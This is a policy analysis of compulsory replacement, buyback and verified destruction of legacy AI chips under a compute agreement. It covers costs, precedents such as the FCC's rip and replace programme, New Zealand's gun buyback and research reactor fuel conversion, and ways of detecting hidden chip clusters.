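Remote shutdown would fail on any chip that its owner had kept offline or never updated. Many data centres run open-source operating systems, so their owners could delete any check for banned GPUs.

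If the first update were secure enough to shut a chip down against its owner's wishes, the regulator could use the update as an operating licence and let the owner keep the chip. Remote shutdown would therefore work best on the chips that least need replacing. The scheme depends on the police finding the other chips, and the government needs a register for that.

### Buying chips without scrapping them

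Scher and colleagues have the most developed buyback proposal. Their draft treaty would move chips into monitored data centres. Governments could buy chips outright and install them there. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price and certify their destruction.

Scher and colleagues rate compensation as very useful for bringing in clusters of about 100 H100-equivalents or fewer and somewhat useful at around 1,000. They don't list it as useful for larger clusters, presumably because governments already know where those are and can give their owners orders. They expect compensation to be less useful for reassuring other countries, since a government could run a generous buyback and still hide its own chips.

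Some people want to go much further and dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. One suggestion is for governments to buy out the companies and pay a large mark-up to anyone who hands over chips the authorities didn't know about. There may be many such chips, because Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

A mark-up makes sense for these chips because the offer has to beat the black-market price, but it would tempt registered owners to report chips as lost and sell them back through a friend. A government could limit this by checking serial numbers against manufacturers' sales records and paying the higher price only for chips that were already unaccounted for when it announced the scheme.

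### Voluntary or compulsory?

A voluntary programme would be easier to pass, but Scher and colleagues doubt that it could provide enough assurance. Some owners would refuse to take part, and even willing governments would suspect each other of holding chips back.

A voluntary programme would also attract the wrong chips. If the government offered $10,000 per H100, companies would sell the ones they had stopped using. Anyone running a forbidden model would keep theirs, as would any business that earned more than $10,000 from each chip. The government could spend a great deal without removing much of the computing power it was worried about.

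Even if replacement is compulsory, owners may wait until the deadline. An owner who rents out an H100 for 70% of the year at $2 an hour earns about $12,300, or $11,300 after electricity at the rates assumed earlier. If the government offered a fixed sum until the deadline, the owner would do best to wait until the last day. To make early surrender worthwhile, the payment would have to fall by about $940 a month.

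A direct exchange avoids this problem. An owner who receives a compliant chip of equal capacity when handing over the old one loses little income and has no reason to wait. But the government must then obtain the new chips before it can collect the old ones.

### How much to pay, and whom

Compensation could follow the value in the owner's accounts (book value) or the price the chip would fetch on the market. For an H100 bought three years ago for $31,250, the results might be:

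| Basis | Payment |
|---|---|
| Book value, written off evenly over six years | $15,625 |
| Book value, written off evenly over five years | $12,500 |
| Market value, falling 30% a year | $10,719 |
| A quarter of the original price | $7,813 |

The 30% is the yearly fall in the price of a given amount of chip speed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The last row corresponds to the minimum value that Nvidia guarantees for some leased chips.

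Book value is easy to look up but can be unfair. Two companies with identical chips would receive different amounts if they had chosen to write them off over different periods, and an owner who had fully written off a chip would get nothing for it even if it still worked. Market value is closer to what the owner loses, but the price of old chips would collapse once a government announced that they would become illegal. The government would have to use prices from before the announcement and pay only for chips owned by then. Otherwise, traders would buy old chips cheaply and sell them to the government at the earlier price.

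In the United States, the Constitution would set a minimum on what the government could pay. Scher and colleagues suggest using eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation for property taken this way, and courts usually base the amount on fair market value.

A government could try to save money by banning the use of old chips without taking them. Owners would argue that such a ban amounts to confiscation. The outcome is hard to predict, but the ban would probably be easier to defend if owners could still use their chips in a monitored data centre.

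It may also be unclear who should receive the money. Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing* describes a $500 billion arrangement under which technology companies lease Nvidia's chips from finance companies, which keep legal title. The finance company would presumably receive the compensation, while the technology company would lose the computing power and might still owe rent. A replacement law would need to cover what happens to the lease.

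Nvidia could lose money too, because it has promised the financiers that the chips will keep at least 25% of their original value. If the full $500 billion went into chips and a ban made them worthless, Nvidia could owe up to $125 billion, assuming the guarantee covers a change in the law. The customers have no direct claim on the guarantee.

Leasing could also make replacement easier. The loans run for three to five years, and a lease can set terms for swapping old chips for newer models. If a government announced its requirements early enough, it could make every new lease include a right to substitute compliant chips. Finance companies would then replace many legacy chips on a commercial schedule, and the public would pay to replace the rest.

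### Who pays?

If owners had to replace their chips at their own expense, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would bear most of the cost, since they hold 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. They could raise the money more easily than a university could, but they could fairly object that the chips were legal when they bought them.

Taxpayers could pay instead, but much of the money would go to some of the richest companies in the world. A compromise would be to compensate small owners in full and large ones only in part, or to let large owners keep their chips under supervision.

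The manufacturers are the other candidates, because they would sell the replacements, but that also gives them a conflict of interest. Only Nvidia can sign new firmware for its chips, so a regulator deciding between a retrofit and a replacement would depend heavily on Nvidia's account of what the old chips could do. If Nvidia said that a secure update was impossible, it might gain hundreds of billions of dollars in sales. A government could reduce the temptation by paying for an independent assessment and by requiring manufacturers to sell mandatory replacements at a discount.

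### A rough budget

Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at $500,000, or $31,250 each. At that price, the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost $631 billion. If the average chip had lost half its value, compensation would be about $316 billion.

Both the price and the coverage could change this a great deal. Astral Codex Ten gives a price of $40,000 for an H100, and an estimate cited earlier valued advanced chips at $25,000. The table gives the cost before any reduction for age:

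| Chips covered | H100-equivalents | At $25,000 | At $31,250 | At $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sold by the end of 2025 | 20.2 million | $505 billion | $631 billion | $808 billion |
| All except the A100, H20 and TPU v5e | 19.2 million | $481 billion | $601 billion | $769 billion |
| Owners outside the five largest companies | 5.9 million | $146 billion | $183 billion | $234 billion |
| Smaller or unknown owners only | 3.36 million | $84 billion | $105 billion | $134 billion |

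These totals assume every H100-equivalent costs the same as an H100, which is a simplification. Google, for example, has its own chips made and probably pays less for the same amount of computing.

All these figures fall as the chips age. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, they keep 49% after two years and 34% after three, which would reduce the $631 billion to $309 billion or $217 billion. Old chips may hold their value better than that when computing is scarce. According to Pinsent Masons, Nvidia points out that its six-year-old A100s are still in commercial use and that rental prices for newer chips have risen.

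Another way to estimate the cost is to price new equipment of equal capacity. The newsletter The Fog Signal gives a price of $2.8–3.4 million for a GB200 NVL72, a rack equivalent to about 180 H100s. This is roughly $16,000–19,000 per H100-equivalent, or $314–382 billion for the whole stock. The newsletter's prices are hard to trace, but they are consistent with the $37,000 B200 mentioned earlier. One B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so it costs about $14,800 per H100-equivalent, excluding the server.

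The two methods are alternatives, because an owner who receives an equivalent new chip doesn't also need the cash value of the old one. For the university, they come to nearly the same amount. Its 64 A100s are worth an assumed $320,000, and eight B200s with the same total speed would cost $296,000, plus the cost of servers to hold them.

### Fitting the new chips

Installation could add substantially to the cost. Current chips often need different servers, power supplies and cooling from those they replace, so a technician can't simply swap an H100 for a newer chip. If installation added 10% to a central figure of $350 billion for new equipment, it would cost $35 billion.

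Downtime depends on how much of the building has to change. If each H100-equivalent stood idle for two weeks and would otherwise have earned $2 an hour, the lost income would be $672 per unit, or about $14 billion in all. If installing liquid cooling closed the hall for six months, the loss would be $8,760 per unit, or about $177 billion if every hall closed for that long.

With two weeks of downtime, the full programme would cost about $400 billion. If all the old chips were H100s and were replaced by B200s, electricity savings would recover only about $6 billion of that a year, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

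The $400 billion also includes equipment that owners would have bought later anyway. A company that had to replace its chips in 2027 instead of 2029 would lose two years of use from the old ones, but it would not need to buy again in 2029. The extra cost comes from buying early, at a higher price, and is smaller for older chips.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are committing over $700 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure, according to McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*. A $400 billion programme would equal 57% of that if completed in one year, or 19% a year if spread over three. The industry could probably finance it, but would have to delay much of its planned expansion.

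### Enough factories?

Replacement chips would take time to make, even if the money were available. If the world's stock of computing power doubles each year, its net growth over a year equals the stock at the start of that year. Replacing that entire stock within the year would use up all the growth, so total capacity would not increase.

At the faster growth rate of 2.6 times a year, annual net additions are 1.6 times the starting stock, so replacing the whole stock would take about seven and a half months' worth of additions. A slower plan might reserve a quarter of the additions for replacements. By the end of the first year, compliant chips would have replaced 40% of the legacy stock, and total capacity would have grown 2.2-fold instead of 2.6-fold.

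Other customers have already claimed much of the output. The consultancy Deloitte says the chips for 2026 are already ordered and in backlog, and Pinsent Masons notes that buyers face allocation queues however they pay. A government that wanted millions of compliant chips quickly would have to join the queue, outbid other customers or use legal powers to move ahead of them. Outbidding them would raise the price for everyone, including the programme.

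A replacement programme also needs secure chips to offer in exchange. If adding secure hardware to the leading designs takes one to four years, a programme that began collecting chips today would replace old unsecured chips with new unsecured ones. Until secure chips are available, it would be better to register the old chips and restrict their resale.

Delaying a replacement programme would make it more expensive. If the stock grows 2.6-fold each year while the price of a given amount of computing falls 30%, the value of the stock grows 1.82-fold. It would rise from $631 billion at the end of 2025 to about $1.15 trillion a year later and $2.1 trillion a year after that. The cheapest way to limit the increase in cost is to make new chips easier to control before selling them, even if the first versions are imperfect.

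### Which chips should go first?

Scher and colleagues would deal with the largest clusters first, because a dangerous training run could happen there soonest. That is the right order for finding and monitoring chips, but money for replacing them might do more good if it went to small sites first, since these cost far more per chip to inspect.

A programme limited to smaller and unknown owners would cost $105 billion at the 2025 price, or about $53 billion if their chips had lost half their value. The lower figure is less than 8% of the four companies' capital spending in 2026. The large companies would keep their legacy chips under supervision until they wore out or somebody developed a good retrofit. This would leave most of the old computing power in place, so it makes sense only if governments trust the supervision.

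Some small owners may not need a new chip. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, argues that spreading chips among many small owners would make them much harder to consolidate later. It recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and promoting cloud access instead.

A buyback could follow the same principle by paying in computing time. The university's $320,000 would buy 160,000 hours on an H100 at $2 an hour. If its researchers used the equivalent of 20 H100s for a quarter of each year, the credit would last more than three and a half years. The researchers would lose some independence, since the cloud company could raise its prices or refuse to run an experiment. The university would also have no hardware left when the credit ran out.

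Most proposals leave out ordinary consumer devices. Plan A, a July 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together, would not take away anyone's existing laptop or phone, according to Astral Codex Ten. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, the plan would cap and tax it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

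Aarne and Petrie considered recalling gaming cards impractical, but price isn't the main obstacle. At $1,000 each, buying back the 50 million cards assumed earlier would cost $50 billion, about the same as the programme for smaller owners.

### Where do the old chips go?

A replacement programme achieves nothing if the old chips are used elsewhere. Owners would want to sell them because that would recover the most money. A company that received a free replacement could sell its old H100 to a buyer in another country, and both chips would then be running.

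Existing rules would stop only some of these sales. Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it will not cover sales inside the United States. Plan A would require government permission for every resale of an AI chip. Pinsent Masons warn that it may be unclear who is responsible for export compliance when a finance company leases a chip to a second customer.

Ansari describes research that uses customs data to track semiconductor shipments and identify the countries that middlemen use to get around export controls. Officials could apply the same methods to used equipment. They would probably notice a sudden increase in shipments of old servers to one country more easily than a few chips in someone's luggage.

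### Why recycling can put chips back to work

Sending the chips to an ordinary recycler doesn't ensure that they stay off the market. A recycler makes money by selling whatever is worth most, and a working chip is worth far more than the metal in it. If the metals in an eight-chip server were worth $500 (a figure assumed for illustration) and the chips had kept half their value, the chips would sell for $125,000, or 250 times as much. A company could truthfully report that it had sent the server for recycling even if the chips were then resold.

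Broken equipment can also contain working chips. A server may fail because of a power supply, a fan or one faulty chip out of eight, and a repair shop can combine the good parts of several servers. If 5% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents failed each year and half of those were repairable, the repairable half would provide enough computing power for 25 clusters of 20,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues therefore want officials to watch the chip repair business as well as smugglers.

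Ordinary disposal practices were not designed to ensure that replaced AI chips are destroyed. Data centres often wipe or shred old disks because they hold customers' data. An AI chip's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the owner has no similar reason to shred the chip. The United States has no general federal law on recycling electronics, and European Union waste law ranks reuse above recycling and recycling above disposal. A rule requiring owners to destroy working chips would need to override the usual preference for reuse.

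Replacing all the servers would produce about 325,000 tonnes of waste equipment, assuming the 20 million chips sit eight to a server and each server weighs 130 kilograms. Most of that would be metal casing, cooling parts and cables, which recyclers could handle normally once somebody had removed the chips.

### Proving that a chip is gone

Verified destruction means that an inspector confirms which chip is being destroyed and watches it happen. In Scher and colleagues' agreement, owners could not destroy chips without oversight, and nobody could salvage or sell their components without permission. Aarne and Petrie suggest something similar for failed FlexHEG devices, which owners would send to a trusted facility. Combined with a register, the process might go like this:

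1. An inspector compares the chip's serial number with the register. If the chip works and supports attestation, it also signs a random number, so the owner can't substitute a different chip with a copied label.
2. The chip travels to the facility in a container that shows signs of tampering.
3. Staff crush the processor and its memory while the inspector watches.
4. The inspector signs a certificate, and the registry closes the chip's entry.

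Ansari compares this kind of registry to the records nuclear inspectors keep of radioactive material. Every chip should either be at its registered address or have a certificate.

The most obvious fraud would be to hand in a worthless chip with an H100's label and keep the real one. Testing a sample would catch this if the fraud were large. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every 1,000 new FlexHEG devices for tampering, which would have a 63% chance of finding at least one bad device if 1,000 had been tampered with. Testing old chips at the same rate would almost certainly expose an owner who handed in 20,000 fakes, but would have only a 6% chance of catching one who handed in 64. Inspectors would need to test about one chip in ten to be nearly certain of catching the smaller fraud.

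Destroying 20 million chips would cost $1 billion, assuming $50 per chip. The lost computing power would be worth much more. A government that bought the 3.36 million H100-equivalents belonging to smaller and unknown owners could install them in monitored data centres and rent them out. Renting each for $1 an hour for half the year would earn about $11 billion a year after paying for electricity. That would repay the $53 billion purchase in about five years if the chips lasted that long, not counting the cost of buildings and staff.

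Destruction makes more sense for chips that are too slow to be worth keeping, and for places where inspectors might lose access. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments decommissioned the chip factories as well. Destroying only the chips would gain much less time, because the factories could make new ones.

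## What do earlier compulsory replacement programmes show?

No government is known to have collected and destroyed AI chips on a large scale, but several have made people give up equipment for security reasons. The most useful comparisons are Chinese-made network equipment in the United States, foreign AI chips in Chinese data centres, uranium fuel in research reactors, and guns in New Zealand.

### Huawei and ZTE equipment in American networks

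The US "rip and replace" programme pays smaller telecommunications companies to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese firms that Congress considers a security threat. Companies apply to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and those that accept the money must remove all the listed equipment, dispose of it and replace it, normally within a year.

The programme soon ran short of money. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), officials approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, or 38% of that. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the remaining $3.08 billion. The FCC repaid the loan in 2026 after a radio spectrum auction raised $3.57 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). The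 public still bore the cost, since the auction money could have paid for something else.

With the new funding, most companies had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June, about four years after the programme began, companies had certified that the work was complete for 53 of 126 applications, or 42%. An application counts as complete only when all the listed equipment has been removed, so the share of equipment removed was probably higher. If the whole $4.98 billion went to those 126 applications, each would receive just under $40 million on average.

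More than a third of the companies that sent the FCC a progress report in the spring had trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. Others lacked workers or permits, or were waiting for better weather. The FCC gave 26 companies up to six more months. One of them had to relocate a migratory bird's nest, and another had to fly materials to sites in Alaska by helicopter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). Four more companies received extensions in June.

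The FCC also turned down two extension requests, including one from a school district that blamed a worldwide shortage of computer memory without explaining why the shortage had stopped the work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026). A chip programme could easily face the same shortage, because the main makers of ordinary memory also supply the memory in AI chips.

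The FCC has controlled its spending well. It checked invoices against a catalogue of typical prices, and reports that less than 0.1% of payments were improper. Enforcing the disposal rules has been harder. Companies must account in detail for what they remove, but a broadband provider in Utah admitted that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment. The provider paid $11,000 to settle, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The FCC also proposed a $14,000 fine for a company that had refused to let inspectors into two sites. The agency can demand all its money back from a company that breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem. But an $11,000 settlement would hardly deter someone hiding AI chips, since a single three-year-old H100 might sell for roughly that much.

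### China's order to remove foreign AI chips

China's order is the only one of the four cases that involves AI chips, but it is the least well documented. On 5 November 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that new data centres with any state funding would have to use only Chinese AI chips. In the preceding weeks, regulators had told projects less than 30% complete to remove installed foreign chips and cancel orders for more. Officials would decide on projects further along case by case. The version of the report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), adds that the sources did not know whether the order covered the whole country and did not identify the agency behind it.

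China apparently wanted to become self-sufficient in AI chips, and its officials also had security concerns about Nvidia's products. The report mentioned no compensation, so the developers would presumably have paid for the change, partly with state money. It gave no compliance rate or cost per chip. At least one project, in a north-western province, had stopped before construction began.

A year later Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese tenders, contracts and company filings. It found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) designed around Nvidia chips that the United States restricts China from buying, according to The Standard's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects*. The total includes buildings, power systems and plans that may never go ahead. Local governments backed some of the projects. Baptista's *Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline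 of Nvidia-powered AI data centres* describes one in Gansu, in the north-west, where a developer awarded a construction contract in July for a centre with about 3,072 Nvidia chips. The documents don't show whether the chips arrived.

These projects suggest that the order did not stop developers, or the local governments behind some of them, from planning to use Nvidia chips. They do not prove that anyone disobeyed, because some projects may have had no state funding, been too far advanced or been in provinces where the order did not apply. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia still shipped 678,000 AI chips to China, 34% of the market, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. That was 44% fewer than a year earlier, but US export controls had also restricted supply, so the fall can't be attributed to the Chinese order alone.

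National policy may also have become less strict. A draft plan for a $295 billion network of data centres would leave room for some foreign chips. It would require domestic suppliers to provide at least 80% of the core technology, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026).

One reason for flexibility is that Chinese chips are slower and hard to get. After the United States restricted access to rented Nvidia chips in November 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Industry sources said those suppliers could not make enough chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. The AI developer Moonshot warned that losing its overseas computing could increase the time between major releases from six months to more than a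 year.

### Research reactors and their fuel

Many research reactors were built to run on highly enriched uranium, which terrorists or governments could use in a nuclear weapon. Since 1978 the US Department of Energy has run a programme to convert them to low-enriched uranium, which is much less suitable for weapons. In December 2025 NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) announced that the total number of reactors converted or confirmed as shut down had reached 111. (The NNSA, or National Nuclear Security Administration, is the part of the department that runs the programme.)

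The programme appealed to operators in large part because the United States would take back the fuel it had supplied. Spent fuel is radioactive and expensive to store, so a country that converted its reactor could avoid having to store it. By the end of 2014 the United States had recovered 1,264 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium, and Russia 2,121 kilograms of its own, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016).

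Progress slowed after the programme had converted the easy reactors. It converted 18 in the five years to 2008 but only 9 in the next six. Many of the remaining reactors needed a new, denser fuel to support the same experiments, and some early tests of that fuel failed. The planned completion date moved from 2018 to 2035, partly because of these difficulties and partly because officials had expanded the list from 129 reactors to 200.

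Even 2035 now looks unlikely. The total was about 90 in early 2015, so the programme has since added roughly two reactors a year. If the list still has 200 reactors, the remaining 89 would take more than 40 years at that pace. The 111th reactor, in Kyoto, was a difficult case. Researchers from four countries spent a decade developing and making a fuel for two of its three cores. The facility stopped operating in 2021 and, in December 2025, was still waiting for permission to restart.

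The total also overstates the programme's effect because it includes closures. The National Academies found that very few closures resulted from efforts to reduce the use of highly enriched uranium. Most of the closed reactors were obsolete, too expensive or no longer needed. Officials also counted a reactor as converted as soon as it received one low-enriched fuel assembly. The University of Michigan's reactor was counted in 1981, but its spent highly enriched fuel stayed on campus until 1987.

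Conversion also depends on foreign governments, which the United States cannot order to take part. Russia had converted one of its own reactors by the end of 2014, but plans for four more stalled as relations with Washington worsened. North Korea refused to discuss its reactors. The cost varies by reactor, since some may be able to use an existing fuel while others may need years of research.

### New Zealand's gun buyback

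A gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. Less than a month later, New Zealand's parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons and created a compulsory buyback, which paid owners for newly banned guns, magazines and parts.

Police paid NZ$104 million for 61,332 guns, according to *$139m gun buyback a disaster from start to finish*, a statement by ACT, a political party that opposed the scheme. That is about NZ$1,700 per gun, although some of the money paid for magazines and parts. Running the scheme cost up to NZ$35 million more, or NZ$570 per gun.

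The police had expected to spend only NZ$18 million on administration. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Costs and funding of the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* explains that they made this estimate quickly, before they knew what the technology would cost, by scaling down the cost of an Australian buyback by population. The Auditor-General found no wasteful spending and thought the police had managed the scheme effectively, according to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police, but cost blowout* (2020).

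However, nobody knew how many guns the police should have received. ACT compared the 61,332 with a possible 240,000, which would mean owners handed in about 26%, but that estimate is uncertain and the true rate could be much higher. The Office of the Auditor-General recommended that the police try to find out the level of compliance. A complete register of guns before the ban would have made this much easier.

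### How AI chips compare

| Item | Owners | Ease of hiding | Value of the old item | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | Known, with 126 applications | Low in use, higher after removal | Still works in a network | Good, but slow to arrive |
| Foreign chips in China | Companies, local ventures and universities | High for small purchases | High, because they are scarce | Slower and in short supply |
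| Highly enriched reactor fuel | About 200 reactors, mostly known | Low in a reactor | Spent fuel is a burden | Good for simpler reactors |
| Banned guns in New Zealand | Number unknown | High | About NZ$1,700 | Slower-firing legal guns |
| AI chips | Five companies hold 71% of capacity | Low for large clusters, high for small ones | About $11,000 for a three-year-old H100 | Probably faster, but scarce |

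Large owners of AI chips, such as Amazon and Google, resemble telephone companies in that they have accounts, inventories and large buildings that inspectors can visit. Someone with eight H100s in a rented room is more like a gun owner. China already has many buyers of this size, including Shenzhen University, which recently awarded a contract for three H100s.

Restricted chips are hard even to count. US officials estimated in 2025 that about 25,000 of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). The low end of Epoch AI's range, mentioned earlier, is 290,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates differ in units and dates, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

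AI chips have an advantage over the other items in that new models are usually much faster than old ones. Reactor operators who gave up highly enriched fuel often risked worse results, as do Chinese companies that give up Nvidia chips. An H100 owner who received a newer, compliant chip would probably gain computing power, as long as the built-in controls did not slow the new chip down much.

### What a chip programme could expect

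Large owners would probably comply, but late. A programme that removed 42% of the chips it covered in four years would do little better than ordinary wear, which would remove 34% at the 10% annual retirement rate assumed earlier. This comparison is rough because the 42% counts applications, not equipment. Still, a chip design normally stays useful for training frontier models for about four years, so a programme this slow would mostly collect chips after their most dangerous years.

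Small owners could leave a much larger gap. Smaller or unknown owners hold 3.36 million H100-equivalents. If they handed in only 26%, as ACT's figures imply for New Zealand's guns, the remaining 2.5 million would be enough for 125 clusters of 20,000 H100s. The share handed in would probably be higher, because some of these owners are ordinary companies that would obey the law, but the government would not know how much higher without a register.

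Partial funding would be another serious problem. If Congress covered only 38% of a $400 billion chip replacement programme, as it first did for network equipment, the programme would be nearly $250 billion short. Telephone companies could keep running their old equipment while they waited for the rest of the money. Chip owners could do the same. Their chips would become cheaper to buy back in the meantime, but the owners could use them for several more years. A government with limited money would do better to pay the full cost for a small group of owners, which would at least remove those chips, than to offer every owner part of the cost.

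Reactor operators wanted someone to take their spent fuel, but owners of working H100s don't need help disposing of them, so the government would have to offer something else that owners find hard to get. When new AI chips are scarce, a guaranteed place near the front of the queue might persuade a cloud company more effectively than money, and would cost the government less.

The programme should also measure its progress by how many old chips it has destroyed or placed under supervision, rather than how many new ones it has delivered. Michigan's old fuel stayed on campus for six years after the reactor officially converted, and a company could likewise install new chips while keeping its old ones in a storeroom. The records would also have to separate chips the programme removed from those owners were about to retire anyway, or officials could claim credit for several years of normal turnover.

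### Where the comparison breaks down

Replacing AI chips should be physically easier than replacing mobile-phone masts. Most of the chips are indoors, in large numbers, at sites with roads, electricity and trained staff, so snow and nesting birds would not delay the work. If enough compliant chips were available, a programme for the largest data centres could therefore move much faster than rip and replace, but it would cost about 80 times as much.

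An AI chip also remains dangerous when it moves, because an H100 can run the same dangerous model in any building with enough power. In this respect it is like highly enriched uranium, which has to be moved somewhere secure before the risk falls. Congress, by contrast, worried about Huawei equipment because it was inside American networks, so a router no longer threatened those networks once someone removed it and sold it abroad. China's order works similarly, since a state-funded data centre can comply by selling its Nvidia chips to a private one.

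Finally, the earlier programmes had a fairly stable amount of hardware to collect. The FCC paid companies to remove equipment that was already in their networks on the day they applied, and New Zealand stopped sales of the guns it was buying back. But if sales of uncontrolled AI chips kept growing at the recent rate, the chips sold in a programme's first year would have more computing power than all the chips it had set out to collect.

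## Could evasion be found and stopped?

Someone who wanted uncontrolled computing power could misuse chips that inspectors already monitor, acquire new chips without declaring them, or hide old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten organised their July 2026 comparison of proposed agreements around these three routes. They argue that any group of chips powerful enough to break an agreement must be supervised, so governments have to keep monitored chips within the rules, bring every new chip under them, and find the hidden ones. For each task, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the cluster size below which a policy stops working.

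### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

Monitored chips are the easiest to control. Inspectors know where they are and can cut off the power if they still have doubts about what the chips are doing. If an agreement lowered its size limit, more owners would need inspectors and the cost would rise, but inspectors could check each chip as well as before.

All new chips come from a few factories, so governments can follow each one from there to a monitored site. As a last resort, they could halt production. A lower limit would make small shipments more worth stealing, but it would not make chips harder to track.

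Inspectors don't know where hidden chips are, so they have to search for them. Smaller sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more such buildings to search. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search only once, when the agreement began. But if that search failed, they would monitor only the chips that owners had chosen to declare.

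Koopmanschap and Barten considered only whether each task was technically possible. They left out legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A government that refused to admit inspectors could make even the easiest task fail.

### From 10,000 chips to 16

On satellite images, a data centre stands out mainly because of its cooling equipment. About 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. Smaller clusters lose this distinguishing feature:

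| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large, worldwide | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like a hospital's | At most about 30,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 | 117 days |
| 16 | About 0.02 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | No estimate | 2 years |

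The times assume that the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

MIRI's draft agreement would cover clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, but satellites can reliably find only clusters of 10,000 or more. This gap matters most for mid-sized clusters. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could break MIRI's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, whereas one of 16 would need two years.

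Other proposals leave a smaller gap. Koopmanschap and Barten list two that would regulate clusters from 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. The proposals would ban clusters only at 100 times these speeds, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Satellites could therefore help to enforce the bans, but not the licensing rules for smaller clusters.

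The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The true limit could be somewhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and intelligence agencies may do better than public research. But the estimate assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

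### What else could find them?

Sales records are the best place to start looking for hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced 78% of the world's AI chip capacity to a named owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments could trace much of the rest. They think about a million H100-equivalents would remain unaccounted for, which would roughly limit the size of any hidden cluster. But that same million could fill 62,500 clusters of 16 H100-equivalents each, and sales records do not show where buyers put the chips.

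Electricity data could reveal buildings that draw the same high power day and night, but these would include aluminium smelters, cold stores, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137. At 10 megawatts, the list of candidates is fairly short. Inspecting all 1,325 data centres at the top of the range would cost $26.5 million at the $20,000 per visit assumed earlier. At 100 kilowatts, the United States alone has millions of businesses with similar demand, and visiting a million of them would cost $20 billion. An owner could also avoid the electricity company by generating power on site.

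Other signals are weaker. The heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the building, so anyone monitoring the internet connection would see little of it. Sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but only if they are near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are no use for searching a whole country.

Reports from people who know about a site are therefore especially important for finding small ones. Builders, technicians and accountants may all know about a hidden cluster, but a smaller cluster needs fewer of them. If each person who knew had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be about 63% for a site known to 100 people and 5% for a site known to five.

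### What smuggling reveals about enforcement

People are already trying hard to evade US export controls. Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, told Congress in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia chip smuggling before October 2023. Industry sources had told him it was under way by early 2024.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modelled smuggling through shell companies that buy small batches from resellers and through real cloud companies that order large batches and send on a portion. It ran the calculation many times with different values for unknown quantities, such as the number of front companies. As a rough check, CNAS found 132 online listings for banned chips in China.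 These implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that sellers' claims are probably unreliable.

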